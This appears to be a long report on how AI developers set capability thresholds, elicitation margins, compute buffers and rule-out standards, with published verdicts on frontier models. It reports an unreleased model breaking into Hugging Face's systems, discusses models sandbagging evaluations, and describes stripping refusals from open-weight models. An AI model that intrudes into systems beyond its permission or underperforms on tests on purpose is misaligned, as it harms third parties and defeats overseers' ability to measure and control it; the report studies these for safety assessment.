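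Evidence on whether the line continues is mixed. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau on two simulated networks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and found that they kept improving but that the gains eventually shrank. It compared them with an agent that restarts many times and keeps its best result. If one agent makes ten attempts and an identical agent makes one, the odds are 10 to 1 that the first gets the best result, which equals a 400-point lead on the Elo scale used in chess. Restarting therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, however large the budget already is. Across all the benchmarks combined, every system had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. A straight line drawn from the middle of the curve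 would then overstate what an attacker with a very large budget gains from longer runs.

The curves also reflect generous test conditions. A model in the McFadyen study could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and it received full credit if any one of them was right. In half of the attempts, the testers also told it whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Someone writing an attack on a computer system gets such feedback automatically, because the attack either works or doesn't, but someone who asks a model for laboratory advice has no such check and may not learn for weeks whether the advice was right. The same curve can therefore be a fair estimate of an attacker's prospects in cybersecurity but overstate them in biology.

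McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold for every benchmark and did not try to tune it to each one. They describe their results as "a conservative lower bound", meaning that the figures are probably too low. A safety engineer would use "conservative" for figures that are probably too high, so readers need to check which way an evaluator's "conservative" estimate errs.

### What has to be true for elicitation to give a ceiling

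Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, takes a stricter view of what a capability evaluation is for. Its *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* requires an evaluation to produce an upper bound on how dangerous a model will be in a particular deployment. The developer chooses a measure of risk, builds a safer stand-in task, gets the model to do as well as possible on it, and extrapolates from the result to the real danger.

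The developer can set an upper bound on what human attackers could do by having a red team, a group of testers, play their part. The bound holds if the red team is at least as capable as the attackers it stands in for, which an assessor can judge by comparing their numbers and skills. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists likely to attempt an attack, and would mostly be more skilled. The same team might be far less capable than a government's hackers, so an assessor needs to name the class of attacker the bound covers.

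Redwood's argument also assumes that the deployment stays fixed. If outsiders later invent better scaffolds or training methods, the old result no longer bounds the model's capabilities, and no red team can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community. A developer who keeps the model on its own secure servers can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and respond if the model has become too dangerous. A developer who has released the weights can repeat the evaluation but cannot withdraw the model.

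Much of Redwood's analysis concerns models that might underperform on purpose, but elicitation can also fail for ordinary reasons. Testers often fine-tune a model on human demonstrations, which may teach it to work like a person when another approach would suit it better. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. Good demonstrations are also expensive, so a developer may not be able to afford enough of them. Redwood accepts some imprecision as long as a safety margin covers it, and considers how well elicitation works to be a messy empirical question.

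In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think developers may be able to justify the assumption of adequate elicitation when the danger is human misuse, provided the testers have access that attackers lack. For example, testers might use a fine-tunable model with no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product. Barnett and Thiergart see no way yet to justify the assumption for models that might cause harm on their own initiative, because testers would need to find the true limit of the model's ability, not just elicit more than other people can. For misuse, then, the allowance for untapped ability can in principle fall to zero if the red team is strong enough.

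### Testing a model without its refusals

A model that refuses to answer a test's questions scores zero even if it could answer them correctly. Developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version, which complies with requests that the released model would refuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the OpenAI model they studied scored 0 on a set of written questions about biological threats because it would not answer them. After OpenAI modified it, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

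Earlier research had shown that attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and in OpenAI's experiment the model almost stopped refusing requests but kept its general ability. Assuming that an attacker with the weights can do the same is therefore close to a best estimate and hardly conservative. The same study also tested a much stronger assumption, that the attacker can add substantial new skill.

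### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and alter. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a proper assessment of such a release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this for the larger model before the release.

OpenAI staff imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, good training infrastructure, the ability to gather specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker using the company's best internal methods, producing one version of the model without refusals and others with additional training in biology or cybersecurity.

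The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3 as a proxy for what an attacker might get out of a hosted model by evading its safeguards. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary version because it refused less than 1% of the time. In biology, they also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen3 Thinking), to see how much the release would add to what attackers could already download.

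In biology, the modified model improved substantially on many benchmarks. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

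The extra training barely improved performance in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a good approach too early, which specialist training did not fix.

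OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field, and the company released gpt-oss. Attacker fine-tuning made a large difference in biology, partly because the original model refused so often, but very little difference in cybersecurity, where the original model had not refused. A single standard allowance for fine-tuning would therefore have been badly wrong in at least one of the two fields.

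Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do without gpt-oss. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The limited specialist training data and basic scaffolds had the opposite effect, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might get more out of the model.

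The comparison with o3 is also an indirect way to judge a threshold, because it relies on OpenAI's earlier judgment of o3 and on tests that are mostly harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work. OpenAI was by then treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so o3 may not have been far below the threshold. Because the study measured what one release would add, Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small additions could still move open models past a threshold, even if no single release looked alarming.

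### Which attackers the allowance fits

Whether an assessor should assume that attackers will fine-tune the model depends mainly on who can get the weights. Once the weights are public, anyone with the money and skill can retrain the model, so OpenAI's imagined attacker is realistic. The developer cannot take the model back, so the assessment also has to hold against methods that people invent years later.

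If the weights stay on the developer's servers, ordinary users can change only what they send to the model and what they connect it to. Some will get past its refusals, and others will split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. A helpful-only version, with good tools and a generous budget, represents these users well. A version with additional dangerous training represents them only if the developer also sells fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues say that a developer who monitors how customers use a hosted model and can cut them off may need a smaller buffer.

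The full allowance applies to a closed model only if someone gets past the developer's security and steals the weights. An assessor who includes such an attacker when estimating the model's ability should estimate the chance of theft separately. Otherwise a closed model will look as exposed as an open one, and the developer will get no credit for guarding it.

The token budget should match the attacker too. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws on a private computer could tolerate that many failures, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed in somebody else's network could not.

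### Charging for one gap twice

Redwood lists fine-tuning and prompting as the two common ways to elicit a model's abilities. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes nearly everything a developer does after initial training as drawing out what the base model already contains. An assessor who adds one margin for hidden ability and another for an attacker who fine-tunes the model may therefore be counting some of the same ability twice.

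Suppose that better prompts, tools and budgets would improve the released model by as much as a fivefold increase in training computation, and that fine-tuning alone would also be worth a factor of five. Charging both in full gives a factor of 25. If fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to do without the clever prompts, an attacker who uses everything might reach only a factor of 8, and the combined charge would be about three times too high. (The numbers are invented.)

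Double counting is a different problem from multiplying independent upper bounds, and correlation between the allowances does not justify it. A skilled attacker can fine-tune a model and give it the best tools at the same time, but cannot recover the same hidden ability twice.

There is little evidence on the size of the overlap, but most of it suggests that later methods add less than they would alone. After Wallace and colleagues trained their cybersecurity version, they tried several other methods, and none added more than four percentage points. In biology, taking the model's most common answer over many attempts made no difference. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models benefit less from splitting a fixed budget among ten separate attempts, because they make better use of one long attempt. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining several methods gives much less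 than the product of their separate benefits, but they had too little data to check.

Extra tokens and fine-tuning could also reinforce each other. AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, and a model that an attacker has fine-tuned might also gain more. The two methods together would then achieve more than the sum of their separate effects, and adding the allowances would be too lenient. An assessor can't determine whether this happens by choosing a formula for combining the allowances.

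It is better to measure the combination directly. Testers can give the fine-tuned version the best tools and the largest budget that the attacker in question could afford, and report its score. That score already reflects most of the elicitation gap, so the remaining margin has to cover only what the testers could not do themselves. OpenAI's study came close to this approach, since its modified models had tools and the team also tried extra scaffolding and repeated attempts. METR's 2024 protocol used a single margin for later improvements by the developer and for outsiders with stolen weights. An assessor who does keep two allowances should state which version of the model produced the score and which further improvements each allowance covers.

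### Whether attackers will do better than the testers

Some people would object that worrying about double counting is a mistake, because attackers will eventually get more out of a model than any tester. Attackers have more time, and for an open model there are far more of them. They also need only one success, while a tester has to run many tasks many times. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, giving ten models five attempts at each of 71 exercises costs around $35,000, and raising the token limit tenfold might cost ten times as much. An attacker could use the higher limit on one promising target for perhaps $100.

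This is a strong argument for a margin on open-weight models, and Redwood's point about the research community supports it. But if future attackers will do better than today's testers, the assessor should estimate by how much and add that amount only once.

The objection is weaker for the period just after a release. Few attackers have OpenAI's training methods or staff, and the red team can read the same published research. METR's small gains in 2024 also suggest that outsiders find it hard to improve much on a competent developer's work. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that the gap between what models can do and what they have been shown to do has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers' own training now draws out most of the ability that is easy to reach. The commenter thinks the gap may be wider for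 messy real-world work, where success is hard to check, and suggests bounding it cautiously by assuming that with better elicitation a model could do such work as well as it does the kinds of tasks it was trained on.

That assumption would be sensible for a hosted model that the developer can test again in a few months. For public weights, it covers only today's methods, so the assessor still has to add an allowance for the methods attackers will have later.

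## Compute buffers, early alarms and the rule-out standard

Test results go out of date as new attack methods appear and as developers keep training, since a developer's next model may be far more capable by the time testers return. Developers' policies therefore include rules on how often to test, how far below a threshold to raise the alarm, and what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Each of these rules can add caution before anyone has tested a particular model.

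### Turning months into a multiple of effective compute

To set a compute buffer, a developer needs to know how fast effective compute is growing. In a footnote to its current policy, Anthropic uses the example of ninefold growth in a year. If growth is steady, the rest works like compound interest:

- growth between tests = (growth per year)^(years between tests)
- alarm level = threshold / growth between tests

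Ninefold growth a year means threefold growth (√9) in six months, so a developer that tests twice a year should raise the alarm when a model comes within a factor of three of the threshold. In its footnote, Anthropic also considers two years' progress in one, which would mean 81-fold growth that year.

| Growth per year | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Time to use up a sixfold buffer |
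|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 1.7 times | 3 times | 10 months |
| 81 times | 3 times | 9 times | 5 months |

If a developer tests only every six months, a buffer that is ample at the ordinary rate of progress is too small when that rate doubles. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly meant to detect such a doubling, so the buffer would be least reliable just as a model approached that threshold.

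### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised a sixfold buffer, meaning that its tests were supposed to trigger an alarm when a model had a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach a threshold.

A sixfold buffer is reasonable if testing is frequent. Under version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic ran a full round of tests when effective compute had grown fourfold, and aimed to finish within about a month. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, another month of training would bring the total growth to 4.8 times. If that month brought two months' worth of growth, the total would be 5.8 times. A sixfold buffer would just cover either case.

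It is much harder to turn the multiple into a test score. A threshold such as "significantly help people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon" has no value in effective compute. Testers have to predict how scores will rise with scale and work backwards. Suppose that a model would cross the threshold at a score of 70%, and that each doubling of effective compute adds 10 points. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings, so the alarm belongs at 44%. If each doubling really adds 15 points, it belongs at 31%. And if the ability appears suddenly at some scale, no score on the test gives a warning. (These numbers are invented.)

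Anthropic ran into this problem within a year. In an October 2024 review, kept on its web page of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that its tests in one unnamed domain "were not explicitly designed to establish" the sixfold buffer. Anthropic could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it expected that it might later need quantitative predictions.

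The review also disclosed that some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. Any margin between the models and the threshold therefore had to cover both weak elicitation and growth. That may have been safe in 2024, when Anthropic judged the risk from both shortcomings to be low, but an outsider could not have told how much of the sixfold allowance was left for growth.

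Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer in the same month. Its new policy asked staff for informal estimates of how further training and research would change the results. The company said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine a precise buffer size. It also lengthened the testing interval for improvements made after initial training from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

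Version 2.2 kept this arrangement. A fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improved fine-tuning, prompting and tools triggered a new round of tests. Anthropic measured the improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them, although Davidson and colleagues had tried in 2023 to express them as equivalent increases in compute. The policy also required some headroom in case someone stole the model in the months after testing, or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products. Anthropic conceded that these effects were very difficult to estimate. Better prompting and fine-tuning could therefore be another source of double counting, since they could be included in both the elicitation margin and the forecast for the next round.

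Under one provision, if a model was only just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. The developer could then cap the growth that came from its own training instead of having to predict it.

The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and contains no compute buffer. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model.

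### Early-warning tests

Google DeepMind took a similar approach in the first version of its framework in May 2024. It aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Six was the interval between its tests, whereas Anthropic used six as the size of its buffer. A sixfold interval requires a buffer larger than six, because testing and responding also take time.

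Google DeepMind committed to designing "early warning evaluations" that would leave "an adequate safety buffer" before a model reached a critical capability level (Google's term for a capability threshold). The framework did not specify how large the buffer should be. These evaluations remained central to the company's process in version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The alert threshold in the current framework, version 3.1 of April 2026, serves the same purpose.

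A commitment to keep an "adequate" buffer is harder to violate than a commitment to a sixfold one, and harder to check. If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or lower the alert threshold, which is more sensible than keeping a multiple that nobody can measure. But outsiders have to trust that staff will notice the change and act on it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current version, welcomes most of the latest changes but criticizes the framework for still depending on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

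The *Preparedness Framework* ties OpenAI's testing to events and sets no compute interval. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any other new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards do not cover. A model tested just before release needs little allowance for growth in training. For models still in development, OpenAI uses forecasts to decide whether to test earlier.

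Such forecasts can be too low. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing model. To use this kind of alarm, the company only has to compare two models that it can test side by side, without estimating how far a model is from a threshold.

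The response to an alarm matters as much as where the developer sets it. At Google, an alert leads to an investigation and a plan. At OpenAI, a high score on the automated tests may lead to a "deep dive" with outside experts or laboratory studies. If the investigation can clear the model, a false alarm takes up some staff time, and the developer can set the alarm very early. If the investigation is inconclusive, the outcome depends on what the policy requires in cases of doubt.

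### Crossed when shown, or crossed unless excluded

When testers cannot tell whether a model has passed a threshold, the burden of proof determines which safeguards the developer uses. Under a "crossed when shown" standard, the developer keeps its existing safeguards until there is positive evidence of danger, while under a rule-out standard it adopts stronger ones until there is positive evidence that the model is below the threshold.

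Anthropic's version 2.2 set a particularly clear rule-out standard. Staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or the company would treat the model as having passed it. They then had to show that the model was far enough below the next threshold up. Anthropic warned in a footnote that there might be a substantial period in which it could not rule out a threshold even though the model was not demonstrably close to it.

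A rough calculation shows how long that period could be. Suppose that testers estimate a model's ability on the scale of effective compute, that their best estimate is the median, and that the error is lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 in natural-log units. There is then a 5% chance that the true ability is more than 5.2 times the best estimate, and a 5% chance that it is less than the best estimate divided by 5.2. A developer who wants 95% confidence either way can no longer rule out a crossing once the best estimate is within a factor of 5.2 below the threshold, and can show a crossing only once the best estimate is 5.2 times the threshold. The range between those points covers a factor of 27. At ninefold growth a year, a line of models would take about 18 months to get through it, and the two standards would give opposite answers the whole time. Halving the standard deviation would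 cut the period to nine months.

The current policies mix the two standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices meet laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. When OpenAI published this document in May, it described its separate *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The table gives the wording that decides each case.

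| Policy | Operative wording | What triggers the stronger response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, superseded) | "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" | Failure to show that the model is far enough below |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026), automated research | "if we determine that" | A positive finding |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, sabotage by AI systems | "such that it is plausible" | A plausible danger |
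| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | "Determine that the capability threshold has been crossed" | A judgment on all the evidence |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached" | Failure to exclude the threshold |
| Google DeepMind, announcement of version 3.0 (September 2025) | "before specific CCL thresholds are reached" | An approach to the threshold |

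Version 3.4 no longer contains Anthropic's sentence about acting as though a model had passed a threshold. The company now has to reach a positive finding for automated research, while a plausible danger is enough for sabotage. The burden of proof has also partly moved from capability to risk, because Anthropic now asks for a strong safety argument once a model passes a threshold. However, Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and does not commit to following it alone.

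OpenAI's two documents are less consistent with each other. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the rule-out standard as an example of a safety margin OpenAI has applied "out of an abundance of caution". That describes past practice and doesn't commit the company to applying the standard every time. OpenAI did apply it in its first verdict on Astra.

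These texts may change. OpenAI is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because, according to Constantin, it no longer fits the systems the company is building. In late September, OpenAI was also working on a separate framework for safety cases that would cover training runs.

None of the phrases in the table comes with a probability. "Unable to rule out" could mean that the chance of a crossing is above 1%, or above 20%. A careful scientist can almost never exclude something completely, so a strict reader could apply the phrase to nearly any capable model. In February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to confidently rule out a crossing of its research-automation threshold, and said that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

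### Tests that are easier than the threat

Testers can't ask a model to help a novice build a real weapon, so they use proxies. OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to show that a model may have reached the real threshold. Its biology example covers five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release.

Success on parts of a task can greatly overstate success on the whole. If a model gives the right help 80% of the time at each of five stages, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the attempt, only 33% of attempts succeed. An alarm set at 80% per stage would go off while most attempts were still failing. The gap is smaller for threats where users can notice mistakes and try again.

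In version 2.2, Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. To rule this out, Anthropic deliberately used an easier test and considered it sufficient to show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that fails such tasks surely can't do the whole job. If a model succeeded, Anthropic planned to start testing for the full threshold, since the model might still be far from it. OpenAI likewise notes that some of its tests can help rule a threshold out but cannot establish that a model has reached it.

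When a developer combines a one-way test with a rule-out standard, the easy test can in effect become the threshold. Once a model passes it, the test can no longer rule anything out, so the developer has to treat the model as over the threshold unless a harder test is ready. If models learn the short tasks with a tenth of the effective compute that the full job requires, the developer has added a tenfold allowance that no policy or test report lists. That allowance equals about a year of progress if effective compute grows ninefold a year.

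OpenAI aims for tests with both "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of models over a threshold that a test flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are actually over it. If 2 of 20 models are over the threshold and an easy test flags 12, including both of them, its recall is 100% but its precision is only 17%. Such a test is good as an alarm that leads to further testing, but a poor basis for a final verdict.

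### Growth, measurement error and preference

Elicitation margins, compute buffers and rule-out standards all make a developer act earlier, so it is tempting to treat them as interchangeable amounts of caution. They answer different questions, though, and a simple formula keeps them apart. If a developer wants to be confident that a model line will stay below a threshold until the next test, its best estimate of the current model has to be below the threshold by at least this factor:

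- required distance = *g* × exp(*zs*)

Here *g* is the expected growth before the next test, and *s* is the spread of the error in measuring the current model. The normal score *z* depends on the chance of being wrong that the developer will accept. The table uses threefold growth.

| Accepted chance of being over the threshold | Required distance if *s* = 1 | Required distance if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
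| 50% | 3 times | 3 times |
| 5% | 16 times | 7 times |
| 1% | 31 times | 10 times |

Only *s* is an uncertainty in the statistical sense. The current model has a definite ability, testers have measured it imperfectly, and better elicitation would shrink the error. If OpenAI suspects a model of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, its framework similarly lets testers either find a way to elicit the model's real performance or allow for the error by using a conservative upper bound.

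Expected growth is a best estimate of how capable the next model will be. Leaving it out would make the assessment wrong rather than less cautious, because the answer would be about the wrong date. More frequent tests or a cap on training would reduce expected growth, but better measurement of today's model would not.

Two assessors with identical data can choose different values of the normal score *z* without either making a factual mistake, because they disagree about which error is worse. One way to choose *z* is to compare the cost of stronger safeguards, *c*, with the expected loss, *L*, from leaving them off a model that has crossed the threshold. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth adding when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds *c*/*L*.

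OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If an unprotected model over the threshold had a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, *L* would be $2 billion. Safeguards costing $100 million would then be worthwhile at any probability above 5%. A $2 million investigation that prevented the same loss would be worthwhile above 0.1%, which is why an early alarm can reasonably be much more sensitive than a final verdict. (Apart from the damage figure, these numbers are invented.)

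Real safeguards can be burdensome. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical finding could require OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A Critical model could also do more harm than a High one, so the right tolerance for doubt might be higher or lower, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for both.

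Growth is also uncertain. Expected growth multiplies the required distance directly, while the uncertainty in growth combines with the measurement error under the square-root rule for independent factors. If expected growth is threefold with a spread of 0.5, and the measurement error has a spread of 1, the combined spread is √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.1, and the required distance at a 5% tolerance is 19-fold.

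An assessor who instead sets growth at its own 95th percentile gets a buffer of about 6.8, close to Anthropic's old sixfold figure. Multiplying that by the 95th percentile of the measurement error gives 35 times, nearly twice the correct distance, because both inputs include the same preference for caution. If the test is also an easy proxy, that preference is counted a third time. The remedy is to estimate growth and measurement error without deliberately leaning toward caution, combine them, and then apply the tolerance for doubt once. Users of BEPU have to state a percentile when they do this for a reactor, but an AI developer that says only that it is "unable to rule out" a threshold has not stated its tolerance.

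## Do the allowances put every frontier model over threshold?

An assessor who adds every allowance in full will judge a model to be over the threshold long before its test scores look dangerous. This could put every frontier model over the threshold on paper, including models that pose little danger. Whether it does depends on how large the combined allowance is, how close the best models are to the threshold, and whether developers combine their allowances this way. The verdicts that OpenAI and Anthropic have published suggest that developers mostly don't.

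### A 60-fold allowance

The inputs in this example are invented. An assessor places a model on a scale of effective compute and allows a factor of 5 for elicitation, 3 for attacker fine-tuning and 4 for growth before the next test. Together these multiply to 60, so the assessor treats the model as over the threshold once its score corresponds to one-sixtieth of the threshold level of effective compute.

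Suppose that each factor is a 95th percentile, that the medians are 2, 1.5 and 2, and that the factors are independent and lognormal. The formula for unequal spreads then works as follows:

1. The product of the medians is 6.
2. The 95th percentiles are 2.5, 2 and 2 times their medians. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.92, 0.69 and 0.69.
3. Stacking adds the logarithms. The total is 2.30, a factor of 10, and 6 × 10 = 60.
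4. The correct calculation takes the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 1.34, a factor of 3.8, and 6 × 3.8 is about 23.

The true 95th percentile of the combined allowance is therefore about 23, and the chance that the assessor needed to add more than 60 is only about 1 in 420.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the stacked allowance of 60 triggers the alarm about 21 months before the raw score of the developer's best model reaches the threshold. A properly calculated 95th percentile allowance of 23 triggers it about 16 months before, and the median allowance of 6 about 9 months before. Stacking therefore brings the alarm forward by about five months compared with the 95th percentile, which is a long time in AI. The other 16 months reflect real uncertainty and expected growth, so better arithmetic would not remove them.

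If all three factors are perfectly correlated, 60 is the true 95th percentile. Elicitation and fine-tuning both depend on the skill of the attacker described in earlier sections, but growth depends mainly on the developer's training plans. If those first two factors are perfectly correlated and growth is independent, the true 95th percentile is about 35. Reaching 60 would require something that drives all three together, such as a new training method that helps the developer and the attacker equally.

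These figures leave out uncertainty about where the threshold lies. If that uncertainty has a spread of 1, an assessor who also takes the 95th percentile for this factor multiplies 60 by 5.2 and gets about 310, which triggers the alarm 30 months early. If all four factors are independent, the true 95th percentile of their product is only about 50, which triggers it 20 months early. The fourth cautious input adds about nine months to the stacked figure but only four to the correct one.

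### When the allowances catch every model

Let *C* be the effective compute that matches a model's measured ability, *T* the level at which a model crosses the threshold, and *W* the total allowance. There are three cases:

- If *C* is at least *T*, the model is over on its score alone.
- If *C* is between *T*/*W* and *T*, the model is over only because of the allowances.
- If *C* is below *T*/*W*, the model is under the threshold even with the allowances.

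The allowances make every frontier model fail only while all of them are in the middle range, within a factor of *W* below the threshold. Earlier, some models are far enough below the threshold to pass even with the allowances. Later, the leading models are over the threshold and would fail without them.

Frontier models also differ from one another, which shortens this period. Suppose the weakest frontier model is a factor of 5 behind the leader. With a 60-fold allowance, the weakest model enters the middle range when the leader is at a twelfth of the threshold. At tenfold growth a year, the leader then needs about 13 months to reach the threshold. The table shows the result for each version of the allowance at the same growth rate.

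| Version of the allowance | Size | How early the alarm sounds | How long every model fails on caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three 95th percentiles multiplied | 60 times | 21 months | 13 months |
| True 95th percentile, elicitation and fine-tuning correlated | 35 times | 18 months | 10 months |
| True 95th percentile, all independent | 23 times | 16 months | 8 months |
| Product of the medians | 6 times | 9 months | 1 month |

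The claim that stacked conservative assumptions put every frontier model over threshold can be true, but only for one threshold at a time and only for a limited period. It cannot be true of frontier AI in general, because developers have several thresholds, and the same model can be far past one and far short of another.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have decided

The next table lists determinations by the two companies since May 2025. "Demonstrated" means testers watched the model do the dangerous thing or something very close to it. "Positive finding" means the developer concluded that the model meets the threshold. "Not ruled out" means doubt about whether the model meets the threshold was enough for the determination.

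| Threshold | Model | Verdict | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, OpenAI's Critical | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Over | Demonstrated |
| Cybersecurity, OpenAI's Critical | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Over | Demonstrated |
| Cybersecurity, OpenAI's Critical | GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | Over | Positive finding |
| Known biological threats, Anthropic's ASL-3 | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Treated as over | Not ruled out |
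| Known biological threats, OpenAI's High | GPT-6 Astra | Treated as over | Not ruled out |
| Known biological threats, OpenAI's High | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Over | Positive finding |
| Known biological threats, Anthropic's CB-1 | Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | Over | Positive finding |
| Novel biological threats, OpenAI's Critical | GPT-6 Astra | Below | Judged below |
| Novel biological threats, Anthropic's CB-2 | Claude Mythos 5 | Below | Judged below |
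| AI research, Anthropic's AI R&D-4 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Below | Judged below |
| AI research, OpenAI's High | GPT-6 Astra | Below | Judged below |
| AI research, OpenAI's High | GPT-6.2 Sol | Below | Judged below |
| AI research, OpenAI's High | GPT-6.2 Astra | Over | Positive finding |

Five of the verdicts in the table put a model below a threshold, and one is enough to disprove the claim that every frontier model is over some threshold. Verdicts from two companies could not have established that claim.

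### Cybersecurity: over the threshold without any allowance

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on September 1 it announced that Astra met the threshold. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute rises by about 17% in 25 days, so the verdict almost certainly changed because of new evidence rather than a stronger model. Under the rule-out standard, OpenAI tightened security 25 days earlier than it would have if it had waited for proof.

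The proof came mostly from long, supervised attacks on real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes how experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents, additional AI agents that work on parts of the task. The experts watched for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It also found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, wrote an attack that raised its privileges on the machine.

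An assessor who has watched a model do this does not need to add allowances for elicitation, fine-tuning or growth. The main doubt is whether one browser and one operating system count as "many hardened real-world critical systems", as the threshold is worded.

Irregular, a security company, separately tested Astra on 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Its successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers who used the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Someone who reads "hardened" strictly could therefore argue that OpenAI declared Critical slightly too soon.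 However, a model can also meet OpenAI's threshold by carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

Evidence on that route came in December, when the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the network in the institute's earlier tests, and its designers did not plant a way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. The control, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

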